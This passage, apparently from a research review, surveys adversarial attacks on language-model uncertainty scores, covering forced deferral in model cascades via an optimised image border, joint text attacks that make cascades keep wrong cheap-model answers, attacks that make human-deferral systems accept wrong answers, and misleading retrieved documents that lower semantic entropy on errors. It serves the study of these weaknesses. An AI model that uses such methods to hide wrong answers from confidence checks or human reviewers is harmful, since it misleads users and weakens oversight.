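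All these attacks lower confidence, which makes wrong answers easier to reject. They are therefore better evidence that attackers can cause false alarms than that attackers can hide errors. Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They expected such attacks to change confidence less because the models were already very confident.

That high starting point is itself a problem. In another test, they used existing adversarial versions of film-review sentences, which had been designed to cause errors without regard to confidence. These reduced accuracy, but average stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Stated confidence also changed by less than 15% on average when they deleted most of the words in a question. A detector that relies on stated confidence may therefore miss errors even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it.

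### Passing a question to a stronger model

Systems often hand a question over when a model's confidence is low. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system sends the question to a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is below a threshold. Users may want to force this hand-over to get better answers at the provider's expense.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, lowered a cheap model's confidence by adding a border 16 pixels wide around an image. They optimised the border once, using the cheap model's logits, and reused it on new images. The attacker didn't need to know which confidence score the system used, because the border flattens the model's token probabilities in general. They optimised it to move the logits for each token towards the original logits divided by a temperature of 3 or 4. With two tokens and logits of 4 and 0, a temperature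 of 4 reduces the likelier token's probability from 0.98 to 0.73 but leaves it in first place. Using this target helps to preserve the meaning of the input, so the stronger model can still answer well.

On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, the small models' average confidence changed as follows:

| Score | Gemma 4, before | Gemma 4, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
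|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Word overlap among sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The last row shows that scores based on several samples can also be manipulated. But the attack again raises uncertainty and sends more questions to the better model, so the main harm is extra computation.

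Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, tested the more dangerous combination, in which the cheap model is wrong and the system keeps its answer. They searched for text to add to the question, alternating between making the cheap model answer wrongly and misleading the module that decides whether to pass the question on. When targeting the module, they favored changes that kept the answer wrong, as in joint attacks on image detectors.

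With full access to one two-model cascade, the attack had these effects:

| Component | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Strong model | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Decision module | 86.5% | 18.0% |
| Whole cascade | 78.0% | 21.0% |

The strong model alone would still have answered 63% of the altered questions correctly. The cascade scored 42 points lower because the module kept the weaker model's wrong answers.

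The added text also worked on systems the attacker had not used to create it. In tests on cascades of commercial models, it cut accuracy from 91–94% to 74–76%. In one cascade, the strong model alone scored 87%, so the faulty hand-over accounted for 11 points of the loss.

This is the clearest evidence of a successful joint attack on a text system. However, the decision module was a separate small language model that scored the answer, so the result applies only by analogy to measures of the cheap model's own uncertainty.

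### Passing a question to a person

Khanmohammadi and colleagues simulated a system that accepts confident answers and could send the rest to a person. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers under normal conditions. Their attack targeted token probability, and the system used a different score, but in the worst case the attack still caused the system to accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

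For one model and benchmark, the attack cut accuracy on accepted answers from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half the answers in that test were correct, so accepting every answer would have given 50% accuracy. With results adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong, the attacked system did worse than accepting every answer in 8 of 12 cases. When the attack targeted the system's own score, the system did worse in all 12.

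No people took part in this simulation. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) also studied attacks on systems that assign inputs to experts, but with image classification and simulated experts. Neither study shows whether a human reviewer would notice the attack or correct the answers the system passes on.

### What is known about semantic entropy

Semantic entropy can be low on wrong answers even without an attack. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found examples in which a model could answer a question correctly but gave a wrong answer to another version of the prompt, with high token probability and low semantic entropy. Its follow-up, *HACK* (2025), found that when models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, 9% to 43% of those errors had high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and measure. An attacker therefore only has to find a harmless-looking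 change that leads to this existing kind of error.

False documents can also make a model's sampled answers agree on a wrong answer. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, gave Llama-3.1-8B five retrieved documents for each question and replaced two of them with documents written to support a chosen wrong answer. The model assigned higher probabilities to its tokens than with the original documents, and its ten sampled answers were more alike. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 also gave more confident wrong answers when the retrieved text was misleading.

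These results are a warning for any score based on sampled answers, but only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. Replacing two of five documents is a large change, and a model that repeats a false document may be doing what its user asked. The attack also didn't target the uncertainty score. Ren and colleagues measured the similarity of the answers' text, not semantic entropy.

Another proposed detector looks for attention concentrated on a few documents. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93 on three benchmarks, but the attacker in those tests didn't try to spread the model's attention more evenly.

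Two other papers come close to a direct test. *CORVUS* (2026) defeated probes related to semantic entropy, but its attacker retrained part of the language model instead of changing the question. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) found that semantic entropy can be too low on ambiguous images because the model's internal representation of the image makes the sampled answers too similar. It did not test an attack, but its finding suggests that an attacker could alter the image to make the answers more alike.

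In principle, the two goals of such an attack, a wrong answer and low uncertainty, are compatible. If the attacker raises the probability of a single wrong sentence to 0.95, at least 95% of the answers share its meaning, so the semantic entropy must be low. The many possible wordings of an answer make the defender's score harder to compute, but the attacker needs only one of them. It remains unknown how often a small change to an image, or a rewording that preserves a question's meaning, can raise the probability that high.
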